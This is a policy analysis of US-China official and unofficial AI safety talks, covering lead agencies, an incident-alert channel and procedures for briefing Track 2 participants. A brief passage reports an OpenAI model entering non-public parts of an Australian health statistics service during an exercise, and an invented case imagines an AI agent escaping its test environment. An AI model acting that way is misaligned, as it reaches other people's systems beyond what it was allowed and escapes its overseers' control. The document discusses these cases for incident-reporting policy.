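Preparation could not have removed the conflict over chips. China wanted the controls lifted, and the United States had refused in advance to discuss lifting them. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) describes the officials who met in Geneva as mid-level, and they were unlikely to change either position. Center says the Americans took their mandate seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Sullivan says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". These are American accounts, and Chinese experts make similar criticisms of the United States. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting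 U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports a view among Chinese observers that the United States asks for guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Better coordination would have made the Americans less disappointed but would probably not have produced an agreement.

It is harder to tell whether a few telephone calls could have fixed the mismatch between the delegations. They might have if Beijing had misunderstood what the Americans wanted to talk about. But Beijing may have sent diplomats because it wanted a diplomatic meeting, which fits the evidence better, since it passed over a department that already dealt with AI governance. In that case, the Americans would only have learned this earlier, though the warning would still have been useful.

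### People who know and people who decide

The Asia Society's June 2026 roadmap gives another reason why official talks achieve so little, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap". A serious dialogue on AI safety needs people who can test models, assess national security threats, weigh the effects on industry, conduct diplomacy and make political decisions. Both governments have these people, but they work in different offices, and those who understand the models rarely have the power to act on what they know.

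The clearest American case is CAISI, which knows more about testing advanced models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models, but these arrangements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In June 2026 administration officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. The Treasury, which leads the new talks, has the president's backing, but it has done little work on AI, and Bessent has only a small staff. Experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024 to assess the risk that the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Their knowledge would be valuable in talks about weapons risks, but economic officials would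 have to know that it exists and ask for it.

China has a similar problem. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad, but it lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the planning commission, the internet regulator or the army. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Several members test models, but the network itself does not. In a 2024 Geopolitechs comment thread, the newsletter's author wrote that Chinese agencies were still competing to lead on AI governance.

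Because of this gap, a report can reach a government office and still be wasted. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. Someone at CAISI would see at once why this matters, since two laboratories in rival countries appear to be measuring the same dangers and getting comparable results. But CAISI does not set the agenda for the talks. A Treasury negotiator, who has far more influence over it, might take the same report for minor science news.

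### Is mistrust the real obstacle?

The Asia Society claims that divided bureaucracies help explain why talks with China may achieve little even when leaders want them to succeed, but it treats mistrust and strategic competition as fundamental. Many people who have dealt with China would go further and say that the problem is the two governments' mistrust of each other, and that how each is organised is a side issue.

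If the main obstacle is the gap between expertise and authority, talks should stall after the leaders have agreed on something, because nobody can carry it out. If it is mistrust, talks should fail earlier, or fail even when someone could carry out an agreement.

Past failures mostly fit the second pattern. The Geneva delegations could not agree on what to talk about, so they never had a plan that somebody could fail to carry out. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, somebody with the authority to answer a crisis call chose not to. Kimmel recalls that the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis telephone line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

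The lapse of the Geneva channel in 2025 is a closer test, because the explanations conflict directly. The Asia Society attributes it primarily to staffing, since generalists from the NSC and the diplomatic service ran the channel rather than institutions with technical capacity and authority over advanced models. Sullivan says the new administration did not want the dialogue. He served the previous administration and is hardly neutral, but later events favour his account. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks. The Asia Society was still describing the same staffing gap a month later, but alarm in Washington had grown.

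The nuclear statement of November 2024 is weak evidence either way. It shows that two governments that distrust each other can agree on something, but it did not require anyone to test a model or define a threshold. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each side already favoured human control for its own reasons, and that the negotiation was about the timing and context of the announcement.

Talks can be useful even if mistrust remains. Edelman says the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue runs on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Xiao Qian, who appeared with Edelman in Geneva, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

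The Asia Society's argument becomes stronger once the two governments have an agreement to carry out. In September 2026 they agreed on a direct channel for AI incidents. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) reports that they had earlier discussed notifying each other of incidents serious enough to affect national security. To use the channel, Washington needs people who understand what a model has done, can judge whether it is serious enough to report, and have permission to tell Beijing. If an incident goes unreported because the people who can do these things cannot find one another in time, the bureaucratic explanation will look much better, but mistrust will be the better explanation if they do find one another and their superiors decide to keep quiet.

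### What thirteen experts thought possible

Kimmel's 2026 poll also shows how differently people on one side can see the same talks. The seven former officials took part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, while the other six worked on unofficial talks or AI safety. Respondents scored each of the twelve topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress on the topic, given the many ways US-China dialogues fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

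Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, though the unofficial participants saw the topics as more urgent. They differed more on what was possible. The former officials gave ten of the twelve topics no better than even odds, while the unofficial participants were more optimistic about nearly every one. Kimmel argues that weapons threats, biosecurity and non-state actors ranked high in the combined ranking because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align.

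Either group could be closer to the truth. The former officials have watched agreements fail, including a 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking, which depended on proving a government's intent. The unofficial participants have heard more recently from Chinese experts, some of whom now take extreme risks more seriously than they did in 2024, as even Center acknowledges. If the two groups don't talk to each other, the pessimists may miss a new opening when they negotiate, and the optimists may keep bringing home proposals that have failed before.

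These scores are weak evidence. In a group of seven, one person who changes a score from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3, which could easily push a topic past the midpoint. Kimmel relied on contacts and referrals to find participants, so people who think alike may be over-represented. The choice of topics may also have raised the scores, because some came from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, by Siddiqui and colleagues, which looked for subjects on which the two countries already had common ground. The two groups also overlap, since many participants in unofficial talks, like those who went to Thailand, are former officials. The disagreement about feasibility is more believable than the ranking of any single topic, because it ran in the same direction on almost all twelve.

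## Choosing a lead agency and matching it to the other side

The pessimists and optimists in Kimmel's poll would be more likely to exchange views if one department had the job of listening to both. This is the role of the lead agency, the department responsible for one official dialogue or for all of them. By the autumn of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the obvious American lead on AI talks with China, but it was much less clear who handled each subject under him.

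### What a lead agency has to do

A lead agency has to control the agenda. It agrees on a list of topics with the other government before anyone travels, and refuses items that other departments at home want to add. The Geneva delegations of 2024 arrived without such a list.

The lead also has to settle disputes between departments, preferably before the other side notices them. In November 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent took a harder line. President Trump acknowledged both views, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A Chinese official asking whether the chip controls might ease could have received either answer.

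The lead also clears officials' statements before they make them. When the two leaders agreed on an AI dialogue in September, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), wrote that such talks must not "drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports the remark as a limit on the dialogue. Kratsios may have been stating agreed policy. But China wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance, and its negotiators could reasonably have wondered whether a science adviser had narrowed Bessent's offer.

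After a meeting, the lead agency has to get other departments to assign staff, write definitions and report back. It also needs to hear from unofficial participants, though a coordinating office below it can collect their reports. A convener who returns with a Chinese view on incident reporting should be able to find out with one phone call who is working on it.

### Five possible American leads

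Each American department is better at some of these tasks than others. The comparison below relies mainly on the Asia Society's June roadmap, with later events added.

| | Authority | Expertise | Access to the president | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | The president's mandate for the trade talks that produced the AI dialogue | Economics; little work on AI | Strong, through Bessent | Regular trade rounds, but the mandate depends on Bessent |
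| State | Conducts diplomacy; has a bureau for arms control | Negotiation and strategic stability | Through Secretary Marco Rubio | Permanent diplomats, but the technology envoy's post did not survive the 2025 transition |
| National Security Council | Can bring the departments together | Mostly generalists | Direct | Weak, since senior staff change with the president |
| Commerce, with CAISI | Export controls; no power to stop a model's release | The government's best testers of advanced models | Through Lutnick | Weak at CAISI, whose new head lasted four days in April |
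| Defense | The armed forces and their own talks with China | Military AI and cyber operations | Through Secretary Pete Hegseth | Regular meetings, though China cut them off in 2022 |

CAISI has the strongest claim to expertise but would be a poor choice to lead the delegation. The Asia Society calls it indispensable to any serious discussion of testing but politically awkward as a diplomatic counterpart, because its work links it to American assessments of Chinese companies' models, some of which are politicised. American officials, including those at CAISI, have had little serious contact with China's AI safety researchers. People who have taken part in unofficial dialogues could introduce the two groups.

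The State Department's arms control bureau already covers escalation, deterrence and emerging technology, so it could lead talks on limits for military AI. It is less suited to talks about how companies test and release their models, where large commercial interests are at stake.

Defense has the opposite problem to CAISI. The National Security Agency, its electronic intelligence agency, has more bureaucratic weight than any other body that assesses advanced models, but the Asia Society doubts that a core intelligence organisation belongs in the early rounds. The department's own talks with China are more regular than any on AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2–3 November, and talks on safety at sea and in the air followed in Shanghai on 18–20 November. An accident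 with an autonomous weapon would be a natural subject for either group, so the lead agency on AI should know when they meet, even if it doesn't take part.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has also tried to lead policy on advanced models, in what the Asia Society calls "a major power play," and it helped draft the June 2026 executive order. By late November, Trump had replaced the cyber director after a series of technology outages. A convener who had spent the summer building a relationship with that office might have had to start over.

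The Treasury was the best overall lead available in late 2026. It can borrow testers from CAISI and arms control specialists from State, but those agencies can't draw on Bessent's standing with the president. The arrangement may lapse when Bessent leaves, as the Geneva channel did when its leaders left. The National Security Council is better placed to settle disputes between agencies, particularly those involving the Treasury.

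### The official talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in mid-May. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no explicit mention of technological competition in either government's readout of the meeting. As of June, according to the Asia Society, Washington had not issued a statement to match Beijing's announcement of the dialogue.

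The AI dialogue went to the Treasury largely because it grew out of trade talks with China, which Trump had put Bessent in charge of. Sheehan notes that Liao Min, a Chinese vice minister of finance, reportedly helped arrange the dialogue with Bessent before the summit, although China's finance ministry has little direct involvement in AI policy.

The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of U.S.-China economic and trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who manages China's economic relations with the United States, led the Chinese delegation. Stan reports that the Americans proposed incident alerts at the session. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for the alerts.

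Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet on the results. According to the fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next exchange due by November, but had only "agreed to establish" the incident channel. China's Foreign Ministry called the forum the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither name shows whether the forum is still part of the trade talks.

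Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. It included the exchange of testing methods mentioned earlier and ways of keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these subjects. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that the speech also did not make clear whether the incident channel was working.

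Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and three accounts of what they said about AI soon followed. Trump told reporters that the two countries would do "some joint guardrails", but KJZZ found no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

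Bessent's two phrases differ greatly, since a drone's choice of a single target is a military decision but hardly a major operation. As Treasury secretary, he was also describing an unwritten promise that the Defense Department would have to keep. A lead agency that cleared statements would have agreed on one wording with the Pentagon before the television interview.

### What remained open in early December

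The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have been the exchange that the White House had promised by November. The Korea Times interpreted the fact sheet that way in September, and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Two days before the meeting, the governments had announced no separate date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held a working session. Trump's and Bessent's accounts of the trip describe what the two presidents agreed on, and press reports of those accounts identify no AI delegation on either side.

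Less is known about the incident channel. EconoTimes found nothing in public statements about who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either government should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A case from June 2026 shows how much the two governments still have to define. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. This model was American, but the system it entered was Australian and the harm seems to have been slight. Someone in Washington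 would have to decide whether to tell Beijing, probably within hours and with incomplete information.

That official would also need to learn of the incident. The Super Intelligence Force may affect this because its charter, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, reportedly proposes examining whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Without such a requirement, Washington can pass on only what it discovers or what companies choose to disclose.

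The Force has no publicly known role in the dialogue with China. Bessent is only a member, and the Force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report on cyber security, biosecurity and the control of models, all likely subjects for talks with China. In MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, Senator Mark Warner complained that nobody yet knew what authority the Force's chair, Jay Clayton, would have. Bessent's negotiators should at least see the Force's draft findings before they promise Beijing anything on those subjects.

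### Should AI talks belong to a trade channel?

Placing AI in the trade talks brought it regularly before the two presidents. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and The Straits Times reported that a fourth meeting was likely at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Each meeting gives officials a deadline and someone senior enough to approve the result. The placement had less effect on how quickly talks began. The first session came about four months after the leaders' agreement, compared with six months for Geneva. But Geneva had no second round, whereas AI returned to the agenda within days of the first session and again in November.

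The main objection is that negotiators could trade safety for other concessions. Negotiators in this channel also deal with tariffs, rare earths and farm purchases, and they routinely make one concession depend on another. VOA reports that Beijing has tied larger farm purchases to American tariff cuts. A Chinese negotiator could make incident alerts depend on easier access to chips, and Bessent would be able to respond, since the Treasury reportedly helped write the November rule on chip exports. An American negotiator could just as easily withhold cooperation on testing to sell more soybeans.

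There is some evidence that the two governments can keep the subjects apart. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the presidents still reached their understanding on military AI. ABC Color's *China y EEUU abordan por videoconferencia rebajas arancelarias mutuas* (2026) describes a 13 November video meeting of the new trade board on tariffs and agriculture, and does not mention AI. But the military understanding was oral and required little of either side. A more demanding commitment, such as letting the other side see detailed test results, would be a harder case.

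The AI dialogue could also stop if the current trade truce collapses. According to ABC Color, the truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

A channel separate from the trade talks would not necessarily be safer. China suspended military talks in 2022 because of Taiwan, and the Geneva channel lapsed although it had nothing to do with trade. It makes sense to keep the policy discussions where they have the presidents' attention and to protect the incident channel from those discussions. The two governments could agree in writing that alerts will continue if the trade talks break down, and that neither will ask for anything in return for sending one. The channel's staff should not also negotiate tariffs.

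### How China divides the work

China has no single department for AI either. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), its economic planning agency, comes closest to a coordinator. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries but never announced it. Since mid-2023, the NDRC has been the second-listed signatory on important AI regulations, which is the clearest outward sign of this role.

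The Cyberspace Administration writes and enforces most of the binding rules. It requires companies to register models and test them before release. For years its main concern was political content, but it has since turned to cyberattacks, AI agents and other risks. In 2025 two bodies under it published a framework that covers loss of human control and now guides new technical standards. The agency has direct access to the leadership through a party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, but it has little experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials.

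The head of the arms control department at China's Foreign Ministry holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The job is to coordinate AI work within the ministry, though an American could easily mistake this person for China's national coordinator.

CnAISDA, the network of laboratories and think tanks, began partly in response to advice from abroad. In 2024 foreign AI policy contacts told China that it would need an AI safety institute to be considered for a new international network of such institutes. Government bodies competed to own the institute, according to Sheehan, and China eventually chose an association of existing organisations. Sheehan has heard that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC, though it is not formally part of the government.

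Sheehan suggests which Chinese body is best placed to discuss each subject, but does not name American counterparts. The last column of the table below lists one possible set.

| Subject | Chinese counterpart, according to Sheehan | Possible American lead |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue as a whole | He Lifeng, with the NDRC as a logical head of delegation | Treasury |
| Testing and standards for advanced models | Cyberspace Administration and the bodies under it | Commerce, through CAISI |
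| AI policy in general, including development | NDRC | Treasury, with OSTP |
| Scientific direction and long-term effects | Ministry of Science and Technology | OSTP |
| Practical uses and industry standards | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Commerce |
| International governance | Foreign Ministry and the party's foreign affairs commission | State |

Sheehan's subjects do not include military AI, although the most specific understanding of the year was about it. The two defence ministries, whose officials already meet, are the natural match for this subject. State's arms control bureau and the Foreign Ministry's arms control department could support them.

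Sheehan points out that each government chooses its own delegation and that the choice is itself negotiated, so the table cannot determine who will attend. He also finds that the Chinese officials best prepared to talk to Americans often lack power, while powerful officials often lack the experience or desire to do so. A good match may therefore need two people, one who understands the subject and one who can get a decision.

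Chinese coordination is weakest, or at least hardest to see, around the NDRC. Sheehan has heard that one of its vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group on AI, but he could not confirm this and does not know how well the group works. Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, is formally responsible for the NDRC. He Lifeng has influence because he ran the commission until 2022 and is close to its current head. An agreement with He Lifeng may therefore still need Ding's support, and perhaps Cai's if it involves the Cyberspace Administration. The armed forces follow AI through a separate system. The Asia Society describes this fragmentation as deliberate, because Xi has balanced senior leaders' responsibilities rather than give AI to one of them.

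Unofficial participants can help here. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, for instance, are prominent in both CnAISDA and Chinese policy circles, and Yao helps convene IDAIS. Chinese experts may be willing to say which office asks for their advice, even if they cannot discuss the advice. Delegation lists are also useful evidence. The Asia Society suggests watching whether Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is included, as a sign of how Beijing means to approach the talks.

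### A procedure for assigning the work

1. The president names one overall lead in a short memorandum to all the departments. The memorandum should name the office as well as the person, and a career official as deputy, so that the work continues if the secretary leaves.
2. The overall lead names one official for each subject. That official prepares the American position, deals with the matching Chinese body and receives what unofficial participants report on the subject.
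3. The lead sends Beijing a draft agenda and the proposed American team, and asks for the names and offices of the Chinese team. If the two lists do not match, the lead changes the agenda or asks for different people before the meeting.
4. The lead assigns the incident channel to an office with staff on duty at all hours. CAISI advises on what the model did, and a named senior official decides whether to send the alert.
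5. After each meeting, the lead writes down any oral understanding, clears the wording with the department that must carry it out, and asks the Chinese side to confirm it.
6. The National Security Council issues a written rule for disputes and keeps a record of each decision.

The rule for settling disputes between departments can be short: "The lead for the subject decides within two working days. A department that objects may appeal once to the overall lead. If the overall lead's own department is a party to the dispute, the national security adviser decides or takes the question to the president. No official raises the matter with the other side until there is a decision."

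Suppose a Chinese negotiator offers better incident reporting in return for chips. CAISI may like the offer, the export control officials may oppose it, and the Treasury has an interest in both. Under this rule, Bessent could not accept or refuse it alone. The national security adviser would decide, and until then the Americans would tell the Chinese only that they had heard the proposal.

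## Briefing participants before a dialogue and debriefing them after

The official who leads on incident alerts can't easily ask Chinese officials what they would accept, because the question may sound like an offer. Someone at an unofficial dialogue can ask it, but only if the official explains before the trip what the government needs to know and hears the answer afterwards. The pre-brief and debrief are part of the six-step cycle below, in which the timings are suggestions.

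| Step | When | Who takes part | What to ask or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-brief | Three or four weeks before the dialogue | The subject lead, a technical specialist and a China specialist; the convener and two or three participants | Officials ask who is coming and what they will discuss. Participants ask what officials want to know and which topics could cause trouble. |
| Dialogue | | The participants; at a Track 1.5 meeting, also some officials | Raise the questions where they fit, and write down important answers the same day |
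| Debrief | Within a week of returning | The same officials; whoever heard the important remarks | Who said it, in what words, and in answer to what? What did the other side want to know? |
| Written report | Within two weeks | The convener drafts it and the participants correct it | Keep what people said apart from what the participants think it means |
| Use in negotiation | Before the next official meeting | The subject lead and the lead agency | Decide whether the finding changes a question, a proposal or a fallback position |
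| Answer to the participants | Within a month of the report | The subject lead | Tell them what was useful and what to ask next |

### The cycle in one invented case

Suppose early in 2027 an American think tank is about to hold a Track 2 dialogue on advanced AI in Singapore. Its team includes a retired ambassador and a computer scientist who tests models. The two governments have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents but have not settled which incidents count. One candidate is the escape of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, from the closed-off environment where a company tests it. An escaped agent can reach other people's systems.

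At the pre-brief, the official in charge of incident alerts gives the team one written question:

> If an AI agent escapes a company's test environment, would Chinese experts expect Beijing to want us to notify it? Would they expect Beijing to notify us? Please use your own words, and leave the question out if it does not fit.

The pre-brief has to happen early because the other side also helps set the agenda. CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition*, written with Brookings scholars after they had run a four-day dialogue on farming and climate, recommends that the two teams design the agenda together and agree on the main questions beforehand. If an official sends a question the night before the flight, participants will probably only be able to raise it informally with whoever is available.

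CSIS found that breakthroughs often come at meals, in coffee breaks and on walks, so participants need to take notes after these as well as during the sessions. They also need to record the original Chinese for any word that matters. Jack Shanahan told DefenseScoop that his group's American and Chinese members had misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until they put their definitions in writing. Where the Americans said "system", the Chinese might use a word that translates as "platform".

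The Singapore team comes home with an answer, and the convener writes this debrief note:

> At lunch on the second day, a technical expert from a Chinese AI laboratory said, in answer to our question, that Beijing "would probably accept" an arrangement in which each side notifies the other when an agent leaves its test environment and reaches somebody else's systems. The Chinese word for "notify" was *tongbao*. The expert called this a personal view, named no office that shares it, and said that nobody would hand over technical logs. A second Chinese participant, from a foreign policy institute, asked whether Washington would publish the notices. Two of us heard the exchange and agree on the wording. We did not ask how soon a notice would have to arrive.

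The note records that the Americans raised the subject, because an expert who volunteers an idea may be doing something different from one who answers politely. It also lists the questions nobody asked. The official has to use other evidence to judge how likely the expert is to be right about Beijing.

The official then drafts a line for the paper that the American negotiators will carry into the next Track 1 meeting:

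> On incident alerts, ask whether an agent's escape from a test environment into outside systems would require a notice. If the answer is yes, propose notice within 48 hours. One source has indicated unofficially that Beijing might agree if notices exclude technical logs. Beijing may also want the notices kept confidential. Do not mention the unofficial talks.

The paper rephrases the expert's prediction as a question, so a wrong prediction would do the negotiators little harm. It leaves out the laboratory and the lunch because a negotiator who repeated those details in Beijing could get the expert into trouble.

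Busy officials are most likely to skip the last step, replying to the participants. Here the reply could be three sentences: "The answer on escaped agents was useful. Next time, please ask how quickly a notice would have to arrive and who in Beijing would approve one. I can't tell you whether we will raise it." The official leaves out the 48-hour proposal because participants who know about it may reveal it by accident. Even this short reply gives the convener a reason to report again and a better question for the next round.

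### Listening, asking and floating an idea

In Singapore, the officials gave the participants a question. The officials could have been less involved and only listened, or more involved and asked a participant to float an idea.

An official who only listens hears the team's plans before the trip and asks afterwards what it learned. With this approach, the Singapore team might have spent two days on export controls without mentioning escaped agents. But its members could have said truthfully that nobody had given them anything to raise, and the government would have had nothing to deny. This approach suits a new series whose Chinese participants are still deciding whether to trust the Americans.

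Asking a question is more likely to produce something a negotiator needs, but it also reveals what the government is interested in. Chinese experts who hear several Americans ask about escaped agents may guess that Washington has had such an incident or fears one. The question would reveal little in this case because Bessent has said publicly that he wants alerts about serious incidents, but it could be damaging if Washington had kept its interest private.

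Participants who bring questions may also look like intelligence collectors. People with experience of these meetings seem to expect that. The former senior official in the Thailand group told DefenseScoop that every meeting surely includes someone whose job is to collect information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because the group wanted to share information and a report sent through Chinese intelligence would arrive faster.

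To float an idea, officials ask a participant to suggest something specific, such as each government notifying the other within 48 hours if an AI escapes, and to report the reaction. Chinese experts will take the suggestion seriously only if they think Washington may be interested, but if they are sure, the American government can no longer deny its interest.

A participant can manage that tension by being open about contacts with the government and vague about where an idea came from. CSIS says both sides need to be confident that their counterparts are privately passing on what they learn. If asked about this, a participant can reply, "We talk to our government, as you talk to yours." Denying the contact would be foolish, because one leaked email could then discredit everything else the participant had said.

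Floating an idea can also cause trouble later. If the Chinese experts recommend it to their superiors and Washington then loses interest, the experts will be slower to help next time. If they discover that a White House office drafted an American scholar's "personal" suggestion, they may treat the scholar's other views as official too. Sullivan's remark that Chinese officials see American limits as a trap suggests they would be suspicious. A participant who starts bargaining over the number of hours on the government's behalf has become a secret negotiator and needs official authority and instructions.

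For most dialogues, giving participants one or two questions is about the right level of involvement for officials. Officials should rarely use participants to test ideas, and then only with the lead agency's approval and through people who believe in the idea and are free to refuse. For example, a retired general who already favours prompt notice can argue for it sincerely, even if the White House also wants to learn from the reaction.

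### What American officials and participants have done

Before the Thailand group's May 2024 session, its American members met with the Pentagon to explain their plans. As far as the published account shows, the Pentagon mostly listened. The members discussed draft guidelines on how armed forces should test and evaluate military AI, which they wanted to bring closer to completion in Thailand.

Part of the group's draft dealt with investigating accidents. Neither country is likely to let the other lead an inquiry into its armed forces, so each would need some reason to believe that the other will find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it has fixed the fault. An official working out what should follow a notice about an escaped AI agent faces almost the same problem, and could save time by reading the draft.

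There seems to be no public confirmation that the planned follow-up meeting with the Pentagon took place, so the Thailand case documents a briefing beforehand but only an intention to debrief afterward.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations has a more formal routine for its economic dialogue, which is separate from the digital economy series in the inventory. The economic dialogue began in 2010 and usually meets twice a year. At the end of each session, the American and Chinese experts write joint notes or a consensus document, and the committee sends it to offices in both governments. After a session in New York, the Chinese delegation normally spends a day in Washington with senior officials. In April 2024, it met officials from the Commerce, Treasury and State departments, the National Economic Council and the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative. The American team has had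 similar meetings in Beijing, including with China's central bank and finance ministry in November 2024.

The joint notes give both governments the same text, which reduces the risk that an American participant will exaggerate what the Chinese side conceded. But the notes contain only what both teams were willing to sign. In the Singapore case, the laboratory expert's remark would probably have been left out, since the foreign policy scholar had not endorsed it, so American officials would still need to debrief the American team. An advantage of the Washington visits is that officials can question the Chinese experts directly.

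Officials went further in November 2023. According to The Wire China, about half a dozen very senior retired American officers met retired Chinese officers of similar rank in Beijing, a week before Biden was due to meet Xi. Pentagon and White House officials had asked the Americans to sound out the Chinese side. The group included Curtis Scaparrotti, a former NATO commander, and Michael Rogers, a former director of the National Security Agency. They had the rank to meet influential Chinese officers but no power to commit the United States, and what they heard could reach the White House before the summit.

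*The US-China Military-to-Military Dialogue* (2024), a summary by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, may describe the same visit. The center took four retired three- and four-star generals to Beijing that month for three days of talks with five Chinese counterparts. The summary does not mention a request from the government. If the two accounts describe one meeting, an official who had read only the center's summary would not have learned that the White House had put questions to the group.

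### How the military talks resumed

The clearest documented case of testing an idea this way is the Biden administration's effort to restore military talks with China. Sarah Beran told KPBS that officials tried out possible levels and topics for the talks in Track 2 dialogues before they negotiated.

The official results came in stages after the November 2023 summit. The Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* records two sets of military meetings, in December and January. Chinese and American defence officials then met in Hawaii in early April 2024 to discuss unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-China military talks on air and maritime safety resume* (2024).

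The ideas Beran described were well suited to unofficial testing. Both governments had held military talks before, so nobody had to persuade the Chinese side that such talks were possible. The remaining questions were practical, such as whether generals or civilian officials should meet first. If Beijing had disliked a suggestion, the White House could have tried another without a public refusal.

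Beran did not say which dialogues the administration used, how the Chinese participants replied, or whether the replies changed the American proposal. The talks might also have resumed anyway, since the two leaders had their own reasons to want a successful summit.

### Did unofficial talks prepare the 2024 nuclear statement?

Shanahan says the leaders' nuclear statement of November 2024 was "only possible" because of years of Track 2 dialogue. Another member of the Thailand group told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the results of the November 2023 summit without unofficial talks. The member said these talks had made officials on both sides comfortable enough to recommend the subject to their leaders.

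The official effort is easier to trace. After the American, British and French commitment of 2022, Sullivan said in a June 2023 speech that the White House would seek a global accord. The Deccan Herald reported that the accord would bar AI from authorising a nuclear attack without a human in the decision loop. Breaking Defense (2023) found signs of Chinese interest before that November's summit, and experts told it that the subject could become an important point of agreement. The summit produced no formal talks on it, but Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, citing a *New York Times* report, notes that Sullivan was to keep discussing it with Wang Yi.

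By the spring of 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. On 2 May, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement, according to The Japan Times (2024). The Geneva meeting later that month probably contributed little, since ThePrint reports that the delegations are not believed to have discussed nuclear decisions. In September, China attended a conference on military AI in Seoul but did not sign the resulting text, which called for human control over nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted the principle, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) noted that China had never said this before.

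The Seoul text called for "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning nuclear weapons, which could cover warning systems and communications as well as the order to fire. The Lima statement covered only the decision to use the weapons, as did the shared understanding of the Brookings and Tsinghua teams. China turned down the broad wording and accepted the narrow wording, which its own experts had already found acceptable. An American official who had debriefed the Brookings team would have had a good idea of which wording to try.

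This is suggestive at best. The narrow formula is also the obvious choice for two governments that want to agree on as little as possible. China may have refused the Seoul text because of its other provisions, or because it preferred to give the assurance directly to the United States. Public accounts do not show whether anyone took the Brookings wording to Sullivan's staff.

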